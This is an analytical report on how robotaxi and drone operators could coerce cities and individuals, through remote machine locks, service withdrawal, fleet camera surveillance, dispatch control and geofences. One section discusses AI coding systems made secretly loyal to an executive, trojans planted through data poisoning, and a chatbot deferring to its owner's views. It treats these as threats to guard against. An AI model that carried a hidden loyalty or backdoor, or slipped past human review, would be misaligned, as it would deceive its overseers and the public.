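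Sellers can sometimes disable a machine after the customer has paid for it. In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of it went to Chechnya, more than 1,100 km away, where the thieves couldn't start the machines because someone had locked them remotely.

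The lock stopped the thieves from using the machines, but they could still dismantle them and sell the parts. The lock didn't bring the machines back, and it was not coercion, because nobody offered to unlock them in exchange for their return.

A remote lock can work as well on a lawful owner as on a thief. A farmer whose combine harvester won't start in harvest week may lose much of a year's income, so whoever controls the lock could demand far more than the repair or subscription is worth. Some American car lenders already use remote locks to collect debts. In 2014 the New York Times reported that about two million cars had devices that could stop them from starting if the borrower missed a payment. Those borrowers had agreed to make the payments, but a lender could use the same devices to enforce demands they had never agreed to.

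Privately owned cars may give a company more leverage than robotaxis do. An update that kept the millions of privately owned Teslas from starting would block few streets, but it would leave their owners unable to drive to work. The police could not solve that problem with tow trucks. It would also be an extraordinary step for a carmaker, because it would hurt the company's own customers and could permanently damage its sales.

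### When refusing service becomes coercion

Wertheimer's two conditions for coercion are that a threat would leave people worse off than they ought to be and that they have no reasonable choice but to give in. These conditions separate the cases fairly well. Uber and Lyft's withdrawal from Austin met neither, because the companies owed the city no service and its residents had other ways to get around. Locking a machine that someone has bought meets the first condition, because the owner is entitled to use it, and may meet the second at harvest time. Stopping cars on an elevated road until the city dropped a fine would meet both conditions for the passengers inside, even if the city could reasonably refuse.

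A firm might also withdraw service from particular people. Uber did so with a program called Greyball, which the New York Times exposed in 2017. Uber used it to identify city inspectors who were trying to catch its drivers, then showed them imaginary cars in the app or cancelled their rides. Uber did this to avoid enforcement rather than to win concessions, but a firm could use the same technique against a councillor who opposed it. This would be a minor annoyance in a city with plenty of other taxis, but if one firm carried nearly everybody, the councillor might struggle to get to work and might never be able to prove that the firm was refusing them service on purpose.

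Dependence on one operator matters mainly because it removes the alternatives, but it can also give the operator new duties. Governments have long required railways and utilities to serve the public on reasonable terms, and have often made them seek permission before closing a line or cutting off a town, largely because customers had nowhere else to go. A city that relied on one robotaxi firm would have the same reason to require several months' notice before the firm withdrew. Once the firm had accepted that duty, a threat to leave overnight would be coercive, although in today's San Francisco it would be ordinary bargaining. Licensing a second operator would be simpler than requiring notice, and probably more effective, if the second operator had enough cars to take over.

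A duty to serve would need an exception for emergencies, when cities want operators to stop. Waymo paused its service in San Francisco in November 2026 after its cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams (Campbell 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It also suspended service in central Los Angeles after protesters burned several of its cars in June 2025, and again during later protests (Gioino 2026, Fortune China). Both decisions look like ordinary caution, but a firm in a dispute with a city could use the same exception as a pretext. The regulator would therefore need the power to demand the firm's reasons and order it to resume service once the emergency had passed.

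## Fleet cameras and police access to footage

A fleet of driverless cars needs even less conversion to watch people than to block a street, because the cars already film their surroundings whenever they drive. To find someone, the firm only has to store the footage and search it. The footage increases the firm's power if the firm uses it for its own ends, and the state's if the firm hands it over.

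### What the machines record

A Waymo car has as many as 29 cameras covering every direction (Neuman, 2026, *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*). Waymo's newer Ojai model has 13. Radar and laser sensors measure the distance and shape of nearby objects, but they can't identify a face. Microphones outside the car detect sirens, and Waymo says in its August 2026 privacy policy that it has taken steps to limit how much human speech they pick up.

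The car also films its passengers throughout the trip, but records their voices only when they call support or turn on the microphones. Waymo keeps a history of each customer's trips, including the route, and infers which places they visit often. For a regular customer, this history may reveal more than the video because it is already sorted by name. Tesla also links location data from the car and the passenger's phone to the passenger's account, according to its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*.

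Pavement robots film pedestrians from close by and at walking pace. Starship's have about a dozen cameras each. Zipline's delivery drones have fixed cameras and no live video, which makes drones like them less useful for watching people than their position in the sky suggests. Delivery drones do, however, fly over back gardens that car cameras cannot film.

### How long firms keep footage, and who can see it

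Waymo doesn't publish a retention period for video. Its policy allows it to keep some information for as long as reasonably necessary for purposes such as "conducting investigations" and improving its products, which leaves the firm a lot of discretion.

In January 2026 a thief rode a Waymo to a San Francisco yoga studio, stole a large quantity of clothes and left in the same car. When police served a warrant in April, less than four months later, the video from inside the car was gone, according to Engadget's *Police have yet to catch a thief who used a Waymo*. Waymo still had the exterior video but had blurred it, and police couldn't identify the thief. It isn't clear whether Waymo also keeps unblurred originals. If it does, it could still identify people whom the blurring hides from police.

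Amazon sets stricter limits on what it keeps from the cameras in its human-driven delivery vans. According to Amazon, the cameras upload footage after events such as hard braking, or when it would help to improve maps, and overwrite the rest. This limits the footage anyone can search later, though the company could change what triggers an upload. The cameras also film the cab, and Amazon collects facial recognition data to identify drivers, according to its *Camera Technology Notice*.

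Many employees can see some live video. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) says that remote staff look through a car's cameras when it gets stuck, and that the company may use the cabin cameras to check for litter, lost property or broken rules. Access to stored footage seems narrower. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that after a hit-and-run in Phoenix, a Waymo roadside worker told a police officer that he couldn't open the car's recordings and that more senior people controlled them. Waymo doesn't appear to disclose who those people are or whether anyone outside the company checks their searches.

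### How American police get footage

American police have four main ways to get a recording from a company.

| Route | What police need | Can the firm refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Only the firm's agreement | Yes |
| Emergency request | A claim that someone is in serious danger; no judge | Usually |
| Subpoena | A formal demand, often from a grand jury or prosecutor, for material relevant to an investigation | Only by getting a court to narrow or cancel it |
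| Warrant | A judge's finding of probable cause, and a description of what police may take | Only by getting a court to narrow or cancel it |

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans only from unreasonable searches by the government, so it doesn't stop a company from volunteering its own video of a public street. Federal law gives extra protection to emails and other communications that a provider holds for its customers, but probably not to video that a taxi firm records for itself. When Waymo insists on a warrant, it is therefore largely following its own policy, which it could relax.

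Courts might limit police use of a fleet to trace one person over a long period. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of someone's phone location records. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, who had hired a company to film most of the city from aeroplanes, because the recordings let them reconstruct people's movements. Robotaxi footage is patchier than those recordings, but weeks of it could raise the same legal question.

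Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order and challenges overly broad requests. Its privacy policy also allows disclosure on other grounds, including to protect the safety or property of Waymo, its customers or other people. The company can also contact the police without being asked. In July 2026 its systems detected suspicious behaviour by two 15-year-olds, who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from one of its cars in San Mateo, California. Waymo disabled the car and called the police. The officers released the teenagers to their parents, and FindLaw reports that police were waiting for the cabin video before deciding on charges.

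Other companies have volunteered footage. After a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, Tesla gave police video from its charging stations that helped them trace the vehicle's route. Serve Robotics gave Los Angeles police footage from a delivery robot that two men had tried to steal, and emails obtained by 404 Media in 2023 indicate that the company wanted to work more closely with the police. Tesla's vehicle was at the centre of a suspected terrorist attack and Serve was the victim of a crime, so both had their own reasons to help, and neither case is good evidence of how they would answer a police request about someone unconnected to the company.

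Zoox has published less about police access to footage. The contents page of its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) has headings on how police can contact the firm, switch off a car's autonomous mode and move the car, but none on recordings.

### Known cases and request counts

The only count of search warrants for robotaxi footage is more than three years old. A Bloomberg investigation, republished as The Star's *Eyes everywhere* (2023), found nine warrants for Waymo's footage in San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona, plus one for Cruise, which General Motors has since closed. Courts may have sealed others. The number has probably grown a great deal. By June 2026, San Francisco officers commonly sought video from Waymos and Teslas, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi*.

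Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. Neuman says this total includes Waymo, but that may be wrong, because Waymo describes itself as independent of Google. Even if Waymo is included, the total combines requests for car footage with requests about email, phones and everything else Google runs.

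The known cases suggest that the footage is useful to police but far from reliable:

- San Francisco police obtained hours of Waymo video while investigating the murder of Ahmed Yusufi, an Uber driver, in 2021. The cars hadn't filmed the suspect's vehicle.
- A teenager in Mesa, Arizona, reported that a man had tried to force her into his car beside a Waymo. The robotaxi's video contradicted her, and the detective closed the case.
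- In April 2025, Los Angeles police published Waymo video of a hit-and-run to ask for help finding the driver, as shown in 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. The police had a warrant for it, according to Criminal Legal News' *Driverless Vehicles Are Newest Mass Surveillance Tool*.
- Police in Chandler, Arizona, asked Waymo to search its database for any car that had been near a crash within a certain period. One had filmed a vehicle matching the suspect's, according to Phoenix New Times.

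The Chandler case best shows what a fleet can do. The detective had a place and a time but didn't know which car might have recorded something, and Waymo was able to find out. The company could run the same search for the street where a journalist lives.

The Phoenix Focal describes several hit-and-runs in which another driver struck a Waymo, police asked for the video but never received it, and the cases made no progress. These requests seem to have been informal, so Waymo may have been applying its warrant rule. Two outside experts suspect that it was protecting itself from liability, but neither gave evidence.

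A firm that decides which police requests for footage to answer can grant access as a favour. It could be generous to a department whose support it wants and strict with one that has criticised it. Nobody seems to have documented this kind of bargaining, but informal requests would make it easy. Requiring police to get a warrant every time, and firms to publish how many warrants they receive, would make it much harder.

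### Doorbells and plate readers

Ring, Amazon's home-camera business, shows how much policies on police access to footage can change. In 2021 Ring began to offer encryption that prevents even the company from viewing a customer's video. In 2022 Amazon revealed that it had given police footage in emergencies without the owners' permission 11 times in about half a year. In 2024 Ring closed the tool through which police could ask users for recordings, but in 2025 it brought back a similar one through Axon, a police supplier. Ring also planned a partnership with Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras read number plates, but the companies cancelled it in February 2026 after a public backlash.

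Ring received over 3,100 legal demands in 2021, far more than the number of robotaxi warrants found so far. It has many more cameras than any car fleet, and they are pointed at the same doors all day.

Flock's network gives police more direct access, because officers with an account can search it themselves, and their searches often include other towns' cameras. This makes searches hard to control. Users searched San Francisco's Flock cameras on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies (Bradley, 2026, *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*), although California law restricts such sharing. Individual officers have also abused the system. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used it more than 200 times to track his former girlfriend and her new partner.

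Police requests for robotaxi footage still go through the company, which slows access and gives the company a chance to object. If Waymo built a search page for police, the delay and the chance to object would disappear, and police could search footage from streets where no town has installed a camera.

### European and Chinese rules

European law restricts the company more than the state. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a lawful reason to record identifiable people, can't freely reuse the recordings for an unrelated purpose, and must delete them when it no longer needs them. Waymo cites "legitimate interest" as its reason for filming streets to make maps and test its cars, which doesn't require passers-by to consent. But using the footage to follow a critic would be very hard to justify, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

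After an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Tesla changed the security feature that films around parked cars so that, by default, the cameras record only when something triggers the alarm.

People can also ask for footage of themselves. In Britain, which kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, Waymo offers about 30 seconds of blurred video to anyone who can name the place and time. This is little help to someone who suspects a firm has been watching them for weeks, because they would need to know when each car passed.

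The GDPR doesn't prevent police from obtaining recordings under national law, but the EU's AI Act bans them from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats.

China also has strict rules on how companies handle footage. Since October 2021, a car that films people outside without their consent has had to anonymise the images before sending them elsewhere, and companies have had to store video containing faces and number plates within the country. But the Data Security Law obliges companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies demand data, which those agencies can do with internal approval and without a judge's warrant. National rules for testing driverless cars also require each car to transmit its position and speed in real time. A Chinese operator is therefore much less able than an American one to refuse the state. Separate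 restrictions address the fear that Chinese firms might collect such data abroad.

### How often a fleet passes one street

How well could a robotaxi fleet watch a particular person's home? On the figures given earlier, Waymo's Californian cars each drive about 280 km a day, and about 1,200 of them work around San Francisco. Suppose that half of this driving takes place on the city's own streets, which total roughly 1,750 km. The average number of passes a day is then

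1,200 × 280 × 0.5 ÷ 1,750 ≈ 96,

or one every 15 minutes.

If a car has a useful view of a front door for 100 metres and drives at 30 km/h, each pass lasts 12 seconds. The whole fleet's cameras would film the door for about 19 minutes a day if no parked van blocked the view. Someone who took ten seconds to leave the house would have about a 2% chance of appearing in the video. But a visitor's car parked outside for an hour would probably appear about four times.

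A quiet street might get a tenth as many passes, which would lower the chance of filming the visitor's car to about a third. Robotaxis in ordinary service are therefore poor at following a person but fairly good at recording which cars are parked where, especially on busy streets.

The firm could get much more footage of the house by choosing where the cars go. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so an extra empty car on a residential street would attract little attention. One car parked opposite the house would capture more footage of the front door than the other 1,199 cars combined.

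### When employees or the firm watch people

Staff have already misused recordings from customers' vehicles and homes. Reuters reported in 2023 that groups of Tesla employees had shared videos from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022, including one of a naked man approaching a vehicle. Some former employees said the software could show where a recording was made. Also in 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had watched thousands of videos from the cameras of at least 81 women. Amazon agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle the case.

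Neither company seems to have ordered this, so the cases resemble abuse by insiders more than misuse by the companies themselves. But access controls failed at two large technology firms, and many people could view private recordings without anyone stopping them.

Uber is a closer case, because a manager was involved and the person watched was a journalist. In early November 2014, Josh Mohrer, who ran Uber's New York business, met the BuzzFeed reporter Johana Bhuiyan outside his office and told her he had been tracking her ride. Later that month, BuzzFeed reported that another executive, Emil Michael, had suggested spending a million dollars to investigate the private lives of hostile journalists. Michael apologised, and Uber said it had never done this. In a settlement with New York's attorney general, Uber agreed to restrict staff access to passengers' locations.

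In 2022, employees of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, used data from the app to check whether journalists had been near ByteDance staff suspected of leaking. The attempt failed and ByteDance dismissed those responsible. A robotaxi firm could plausibly have the same motive, and its trip records and street video could help it discover which employee had met a reporter.

Such a search would be much easier to hide than preparations for violence, since it may need only one employee with the right access. The main evidence would be the firm's own log of who searched for what. Giving an outside auditor a copy that the firm can't alter would make concealment harder. Deleting footage quickly would protect people more, because neither executives nor police can search deleted footage.

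### When watching becomes coercive

The Tesla, Ring and ByteDance cases resemble the hypothetical case of the journalist who never notices the drones, so none of them was coercion. Secret surveillance can still provide information that is later used for coercion, such as the address of someone to threaten.

eBay's staff did cross that line. In 2019 members of the company's security team set out to intimidate Ina and David Steiner, a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter had criticised eBay. They sent the couple live spiders and a funeral wreath, posted threatening messages about their coverage, followed them by car and planned to put a tracking device on their vehicle. The Steiners noticed the car and called the police. Several employees went to prison, and eBay paid a $3 million criminal penalty.

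The surveillance was coercive even when the team made no explicit demands, because the Steiners could connect it with what they had published. A robotaxi firm could drive past its targets using cars that people already expect to see on the street, which would make it harder for the targets to convince the police that anything unusual was happening.

People also change their behaviour when they believe, even wrongly, that someone is watching. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by almost 30%, according to a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. Protesters in Los Angeles vandalised Waymos in 2025, apparently because they feared that police could use the cars' video, though Neuman found no evidence that police did so.

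This kind of caution isn't coercion by itself, since nobody has asked for it. It would become coercion if a firm or government deliberately encouraged it, for instance by warning protesters that it would identify everyone who came and that they would lose access to the service.

Direct constraint, by contrast, works whether or not the target knows about the cameras. If video leads police to a suspect, the arrest is coercive even if the suspect never noticed the car that filmed them. In San Mateo, Waymo also used its control over the vehicle, disabling it before the police arrived. The police said that the teenagers could have got out. If Waymo had locked them in, it would have been holding them by force, based on footage from its own cameras.

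## Who inside a firm can command a whole fleet

When two teenagers fired toy guns from a Waymo in San Mateo, the company had to disable only one car. To coerce a city, someone would have to direct hundreds of cars, and other employees would have to help or at least not interfere. The argument's second premise, that a few people can do this, holds much better for orders the cars already accept than for behaviour that needs new software.

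### Orders the cars already accept

Every robotaxi operator can tell its cars to go somewhere, stop, stay out of an area or return to a depot, because it couldn't run a taxi service otherwise. During San Francisco's blackout, Waymo gave orders of this kind to cars across the city.

Suppose an executive wants two hundred empty cars outside a parliament. Someone with access to the dispatch system could enter the destination, or change the rules so that the system predicts demand there. This might take only an operations manager and an engineer. In 2025 Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer, did something similar without such access by getting about 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street at once. By his account the cars came, and Waymo then blocked pickups within two blocks until morning.

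Two hundred robotaxis sent to a building would probably jam the surrounding streets but leave some exits open, because a robotaxi normally looks for a reasonable place to pull over. To block a particular gate, the firm might have to change the rules on where a car may stop.

Only the first few people to receive the order could prevent the blockade. Other employees would soon find out, because cars stuck behind one another would send requests for remote assistance and the police would ring the emergency hotline. But these employees might assume at first that something had broken, and the cars would already be in place, so they could only help to end the blockade.

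Firms may also check changes to settings less carefully than changes to code. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent files of this type to everyone at once. It took 78 minutes to withdraw the faulty file. Roads close without notice, so a taxi operator also has reason to let staff change destinations and closed areas quickly.

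### Orders that need new software

A firm would have to change the driving software to make its cars hit people or ignore police hand signals. The table draws on Waymo's published accounts for the testing and approval steps, and on ordinary practice at software companies for the other steps.

| Step | Who must cooperate | Who could refuse | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | An executive with authority over engineering | Other executives and company lawyers, if consulted | Only those who receive the order |
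| Writing the code | Engineers who know the driving software | The same engineers | Colleagues who review the code |
| Testing | Test engineers, or a manager who can waive the tests | Safety staff who approve releases | Anyone who reads the results |
| Signing | Whoever controls the signing keys | The same people | Anyone who checks the signing records |
| Staged release | Engineers who send out updates | The same engineers | Staff watching the first cars, if the cars behave oddly |
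| Activation | Someone able to send the final command | The same person | Everyone nearby |

Waymo tests a proposed version of its driving system in simulation and counts the collisions and serious injuries, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). An earlier paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), describes several levels of safety review and a formal approval before a new version launches. Both papers date from when Waymo's fleet was far smaller, so the details may have changed.

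Openly hostile software would fail such tests. But a simulation covers only the situations that someone has put into it, so software that drove normally until it received a secret command could pass. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars had illegal software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. About 11 million cars had the software by the time regulators exposed it in 2015, after university researchers had measured emissions on the road.

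With cryptographic signing, the firm signs each update with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with a matching public key before installing anything. A valid signature proves that the software came from whoever holds the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. Signing can't restrain an owner who holds the key, because a valid signature doesn't prove that the software is safe.

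In a staged release, the firm sends an update to a few cars, watches them, and then sends it to the rest. This catches mistakes but would miss a feature that stayed inactive until the whole fleet had it.

Most of the people in the table could therefore help without knowing it. A small change that made every car stop on command might need only one or two engineers who knew its purpose, plus a reviewer who was careless or complicit. Using the fleet for violence would need more engineers who knew the purpose, and they could hardly test software that pursued people without realizing what it was for.

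### Why remote staff can't drive a whole fleet

A firm might hope to avoid all this by having its remote workers steer the cars. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote workers can do. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, designed its system so that remote staff can't steer, brake or accelerate, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

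Waymo's reply to the senator describes a similar limit, except for a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which the company had never used outside training. Tesla's workers have more power. According to Tesla's reply, they can change a car's destination, lock its doors, restart its systems and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. Internal software assigns them to a car that needs help, which restrains a rogue worker because workers can't pick a car, but doesn't restrain a manager who controls the assignments.

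There are also far too few of these workers to command a whole fleet. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. Many of those cars would have been parked. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, so if its average speed was 15 mph, about 1,600 cars were moving at any moment, or 23 per worker.

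Even if all 70 could drive by hand, they could move only 70 cars at a time. Driving 1,600 around the clock would take about 6,700 people working 40-hour weeks, and the firm would again depend on drivers who can refuse to go, as a haulier does.

Two weeks after publishing those figures, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of remote workers to cars, according to SFCTA. Waymo's letter to Markey had also called the ratio confidential, although the same letter gave the numbers of workers and cars. The supervisors may have wanted a figure for busy periods, which would be more useful than a worldwide average. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

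Bad advice can still get past a car's own checks. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. But that mistake affected one car. The low ratio matters more because only about 70 people can look through the cars' cameras and see that something is wrong.

### Musk's "robot army" and voting control

On a call with investors on 22 October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued for a pay award that would increase his share of the votes. He asked whether he could be ousted after building "this enormous robot army", meaning Tesla's Optimus humanoids. Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army* reports that he wanted "a strong influence" over the robots, though not control.

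The remark is weak evidence that Musk wants to coerce anyone. "Army" may have been a vivid word for a large number of robots, and the robots did not yet exist in such numbers. In December 2026 he expected a useful Optimus at scale around the end of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). But the remark raises the question of what control votes in a company give someone over its machines.

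Musk held about 13% of Tesla at the time and wanted around 25%, which he said would still let shareholders dismiss him if he went insane. In November 2025 shareholders approved an award of up to 12% more over ten years, with over 75% of the votes cast in favor (Meridian, 2025). Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said he would get the voting rights as he met each target and the economic benefits years later. A merger with his rocket company, SpaceX, could give him 56% voting control, according to *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026). The two companies had not agreed terms by early December 2026, and holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares would have to approve a deal, according to *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (EconoTimes, 2026).

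Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. A shareholder with most of the votes can usually choose the board, but has no right to log in to the dispatch system. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together long held just over half the votes in Alphabet, and neither runs Waymo. A Waymo chief executive who owned no shares could still give Waymo's cars orders until the board stepped in.

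Votes therefore mostly affect how long someone can keep giving orders. Musk could lose a shareholder vote with 25% of the votes but not with 56%, which would also let him replace directors who tried to remove him. A majority would make little difference in a surprise blockade, which would probably be over in about a day, before most boards had acted, but it would matter much more in a campaign of surveillance or intimidation that lasted months.

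Voting control doesn't make an unlawful order lawful. Employees can refuse to commit a crime no matter who owns the company, though they may lose their jobs for refusing.

### Whether staff would refuse

Engineers have built unlawful software when told to. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with American prosecutors in 2017, some employees objected to the emissions software, and a manager told them to continue and not to get caught. The New York Times reported that at least 50 people at Uber knew about Greyball, a program that hid cars from city inspectors, and that some had qualms about it. Uber used it from about 2014, but the public learned of it only in 2017, when current and former employees talked to the newspaper.

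These cases may make employees look more obedient than they are. Extra exhaust fumes and cancelled rides are easy to rationalise, but a worker who can see an ambulance stuck behind a line of robotaxis knows that someone may die.

Staff have also resisted openly. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Protest seems to work better when a firm fears losing many people it can't easily replace.

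One refusal may not be enough. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him over Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. An executive could likewise keep asking. Suppose that 20 engineers are each able to make a change, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is

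1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If three particular people all have to agree, the chance falls to 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The percentages are invented, but they show why the number of people who *must* agree matters more than the number who could object. Each refusal would also put the executive at risk, because the person who refused would know the plan. Nixon got the dismissal he wanted, but the refusals became public the same evening and turned many people against him.

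### AI workers and secret loyalties

Davidson and colleagues argue that automation could remove this check. In one of their examples, an AI company replaces senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers say these would hurt productivity. The system would then carry out legal instructions that a decent engineer would have refused.

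They add that a chief executive with sole access to the best AI could use it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to one person. Those systems would help design their successors, with fewer and fewer humans checking the work, until systems with the same secret loyalty had spread into governments and armies.

In a robotaxi firm, the AI that matters here is the AI that writes and reviews software. A car's driving system has no model of politics and can't favour one politician over another. But a loyal coding system could write a hidden command, and a loyal reviewing system could approve it. Together they could replace most of the people in the table who might refuse.

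In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues largely accepted the objection that present systems are too limited. They wrote that AI deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. They distinguished such a loyalty, with which a system would serve its master flexibly in new situations, from a trojan, which makes a system misbehave only on a few chosen inputs.

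That reply is less comforting for fleets than for armies. A firm could close streets with a trojan that stopped cars on command, even if the cars didn't understand the firm's aims.

The reply has also aged. AI now writes much of the code at leading technology companies, and researchers have since demonstrated parts of the mechanism:

- In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass on a preference to another through training data that seemed unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. It worked when both models had the same starting point, as successive versions of a company's system might.
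- In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could give a language model a trojan, whether the model was small or about twenty times larger. The trojan only made it produce gibberish.

Neither experiment produced a system that served one person flexibly and in secret. The nearest public case was probably accidental. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model did this to align itself with the company, and changed the model's instructions. Users caught the behavior within days because they could see Grok's searches, but people outside a taxi firm can't see what its coding tools are doing.

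Detection seems to depend heavily on access. In March 2025 Anthropic had four teams look for a goal that its researchers had hidden in a model. Three found it. The fourth, which could use the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not. A regulator who could only ride in the cars would be in the fourth team's position.

### Approvals, outside keys and whistleblowers

Companies already restrict what their remote workers can do. Waymo lets them use only the tools for which they have passed a test and doesn't let them change their own permissions, according to its letter to Markey. The company also logs every interaction, and in 2025 it had the certification firm TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance. These measures protect the fleet from junior staff but offer little protection from the leaders who set the permissions and hire the auditor.

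Requiring several people to approve a change has the same weakness if all of them answer to one boss. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, which prevents either from starting a war alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone's consent. An approval rule can restrain a chief executive only if at least one approver is someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

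The machines would also have to enforce the rule. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions without permission, and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI had a review process, but the person bypassed it. A review process would be harder to bypass if each car rejected any update without enough signatures. Uptane, an open design for securing vehicle updates, already lets a carmaker require signatures from several keys, though the carmaker normally holds them all.

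An outside body could hold one of those keys instead. The internet's address system is a precedent. ICANN, the organisation that manages it, can use the master signing key only when at least three of seven trusted volunteers from outside ICANN attend. They meet about four times a year. A robotaxi firm updates its software more often and sometimes has to fix a dangerous fault within hours, so outside key holders would have to be on call.

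Signers couldn't read and understand every line of the software they signed, but they could check that it was the version that had passed its tests and keep a copy for investigators. This would make it riskier to hide a trojan, but wouldn't guarantee that anyone found it.

Neither safeguard would stop the two hundred cars outside parliament, because sending them there requires no software update. A cap on how many empty cars can gather on one block would do more against a blockade than the other technical measures here, if the cap were part of the signed software and only the outside key holder could approve raising it. Football matches and concerts would need exceptions, but the firm knows about most of these events in advance.

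Whistleblowers could expose what the technical measures miss. American law protects employees of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers who report safety defects, and they can receive 10% to 30% of any large penalty that follows. Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer, received more than $24 million under this scheme in 2021, five years after reporting engine faults. However, a planned blockade might not count as a safety defect, and the law may not cover someone at a contractor that cleans or charges the cars.

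Aurora promises not to retaliate against employees who report safety concerns, but their reports go to its own safety department, according to Interiano. That department is a sensible place to report a tired worker or a faulty sensor, but a poor place to report an order from the company's leaders. The law should also protect contractors and cover reports of any planned misuse of a fleet. An employee who learned that the fleet was about to be used for a blockade would also need to reach an official outside the company who could stop the cars that day.

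## Manufacturer limits on where machines may operate

Many manufacturers already limit where their machines can go, but a company that sets a limit in software can usually lift it. If manufacturers couldn't lift these limits, nobody could park two hundred robotaxis outside a parliament, no matter how many employees agreed to help. Disputes over satellite internet near Crimea and over trains in Poland suggest that a company can also use such limits against its own customers.

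### How a geofence works

A geofence combines a map of zones, a fix on the machine's position, and a rule for what the machine does at a boundary.

The software uses a simple calculation to check whether a machine is inside a zone. For a circular zone, it compares the machine's distance from the centre with the radius. For an irregular zone, it can draw an imaginary line from the machine to a point far outside the zone and count how often the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the machine is inside, because a line that starts inside must leave the zone once more than it enters.

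| Part | Drone | Robotaxi | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | No-fly zones around airports and other sites | Service area and closed streets | The firm, by sending new data |
| Position fix | Mostly satellite navigation | Satellite navigation, plus cameras and lasers matched to a stored street map | The firm, through its software; outsiders can also jam or fake satellite signals |
| Rule | Warn the pilot, prevent take-off, or land | Reject trips outside the area and route around closed streets | The firm, by sending new software |

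Geofences don't restrain customers perfectly either, since some drone owners have removed the limits from their own machines.

### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, introduced its geofence in 2013, when few countries had detailed drone rules. The system was voluntary, according to DJI (2025). It later had several kinds of zone (DJI, *Airport GEO Zones*). In some, the pilot saw a warning. In others, the pilot could unlock the drone after verifying an account with a phone number. In restricted zones, which covered the most sensitive areas, the pilot had to apply to DJI for permission. Around Washington, DJI restricted flights within 15 miles of the centre and let pilots unlock their drones between 15 and 30 miles out.

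DJI also added temporary zones. Fortune (2015) reported that DJI was working with Airmap, a mapping start-up, to include official restrictions such as those over stadiums during events. A drone had crashed into the stands at that year's US Open tennis tournament.

On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped blocking drone flights in no-fly zones in the United States. Pilots who installed DJI's update got only a warning near airports, power plants and the White House, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the EU a year earlier.

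DJI gave several reasons. It argued that regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight and had not made geofencing compulsory in over a decade. Its old map did not always match the FAA's. Pilots with instant FAA approval still had to wait for someone at DJI to review their request, which could delay emergency services. The company denied any political motive.

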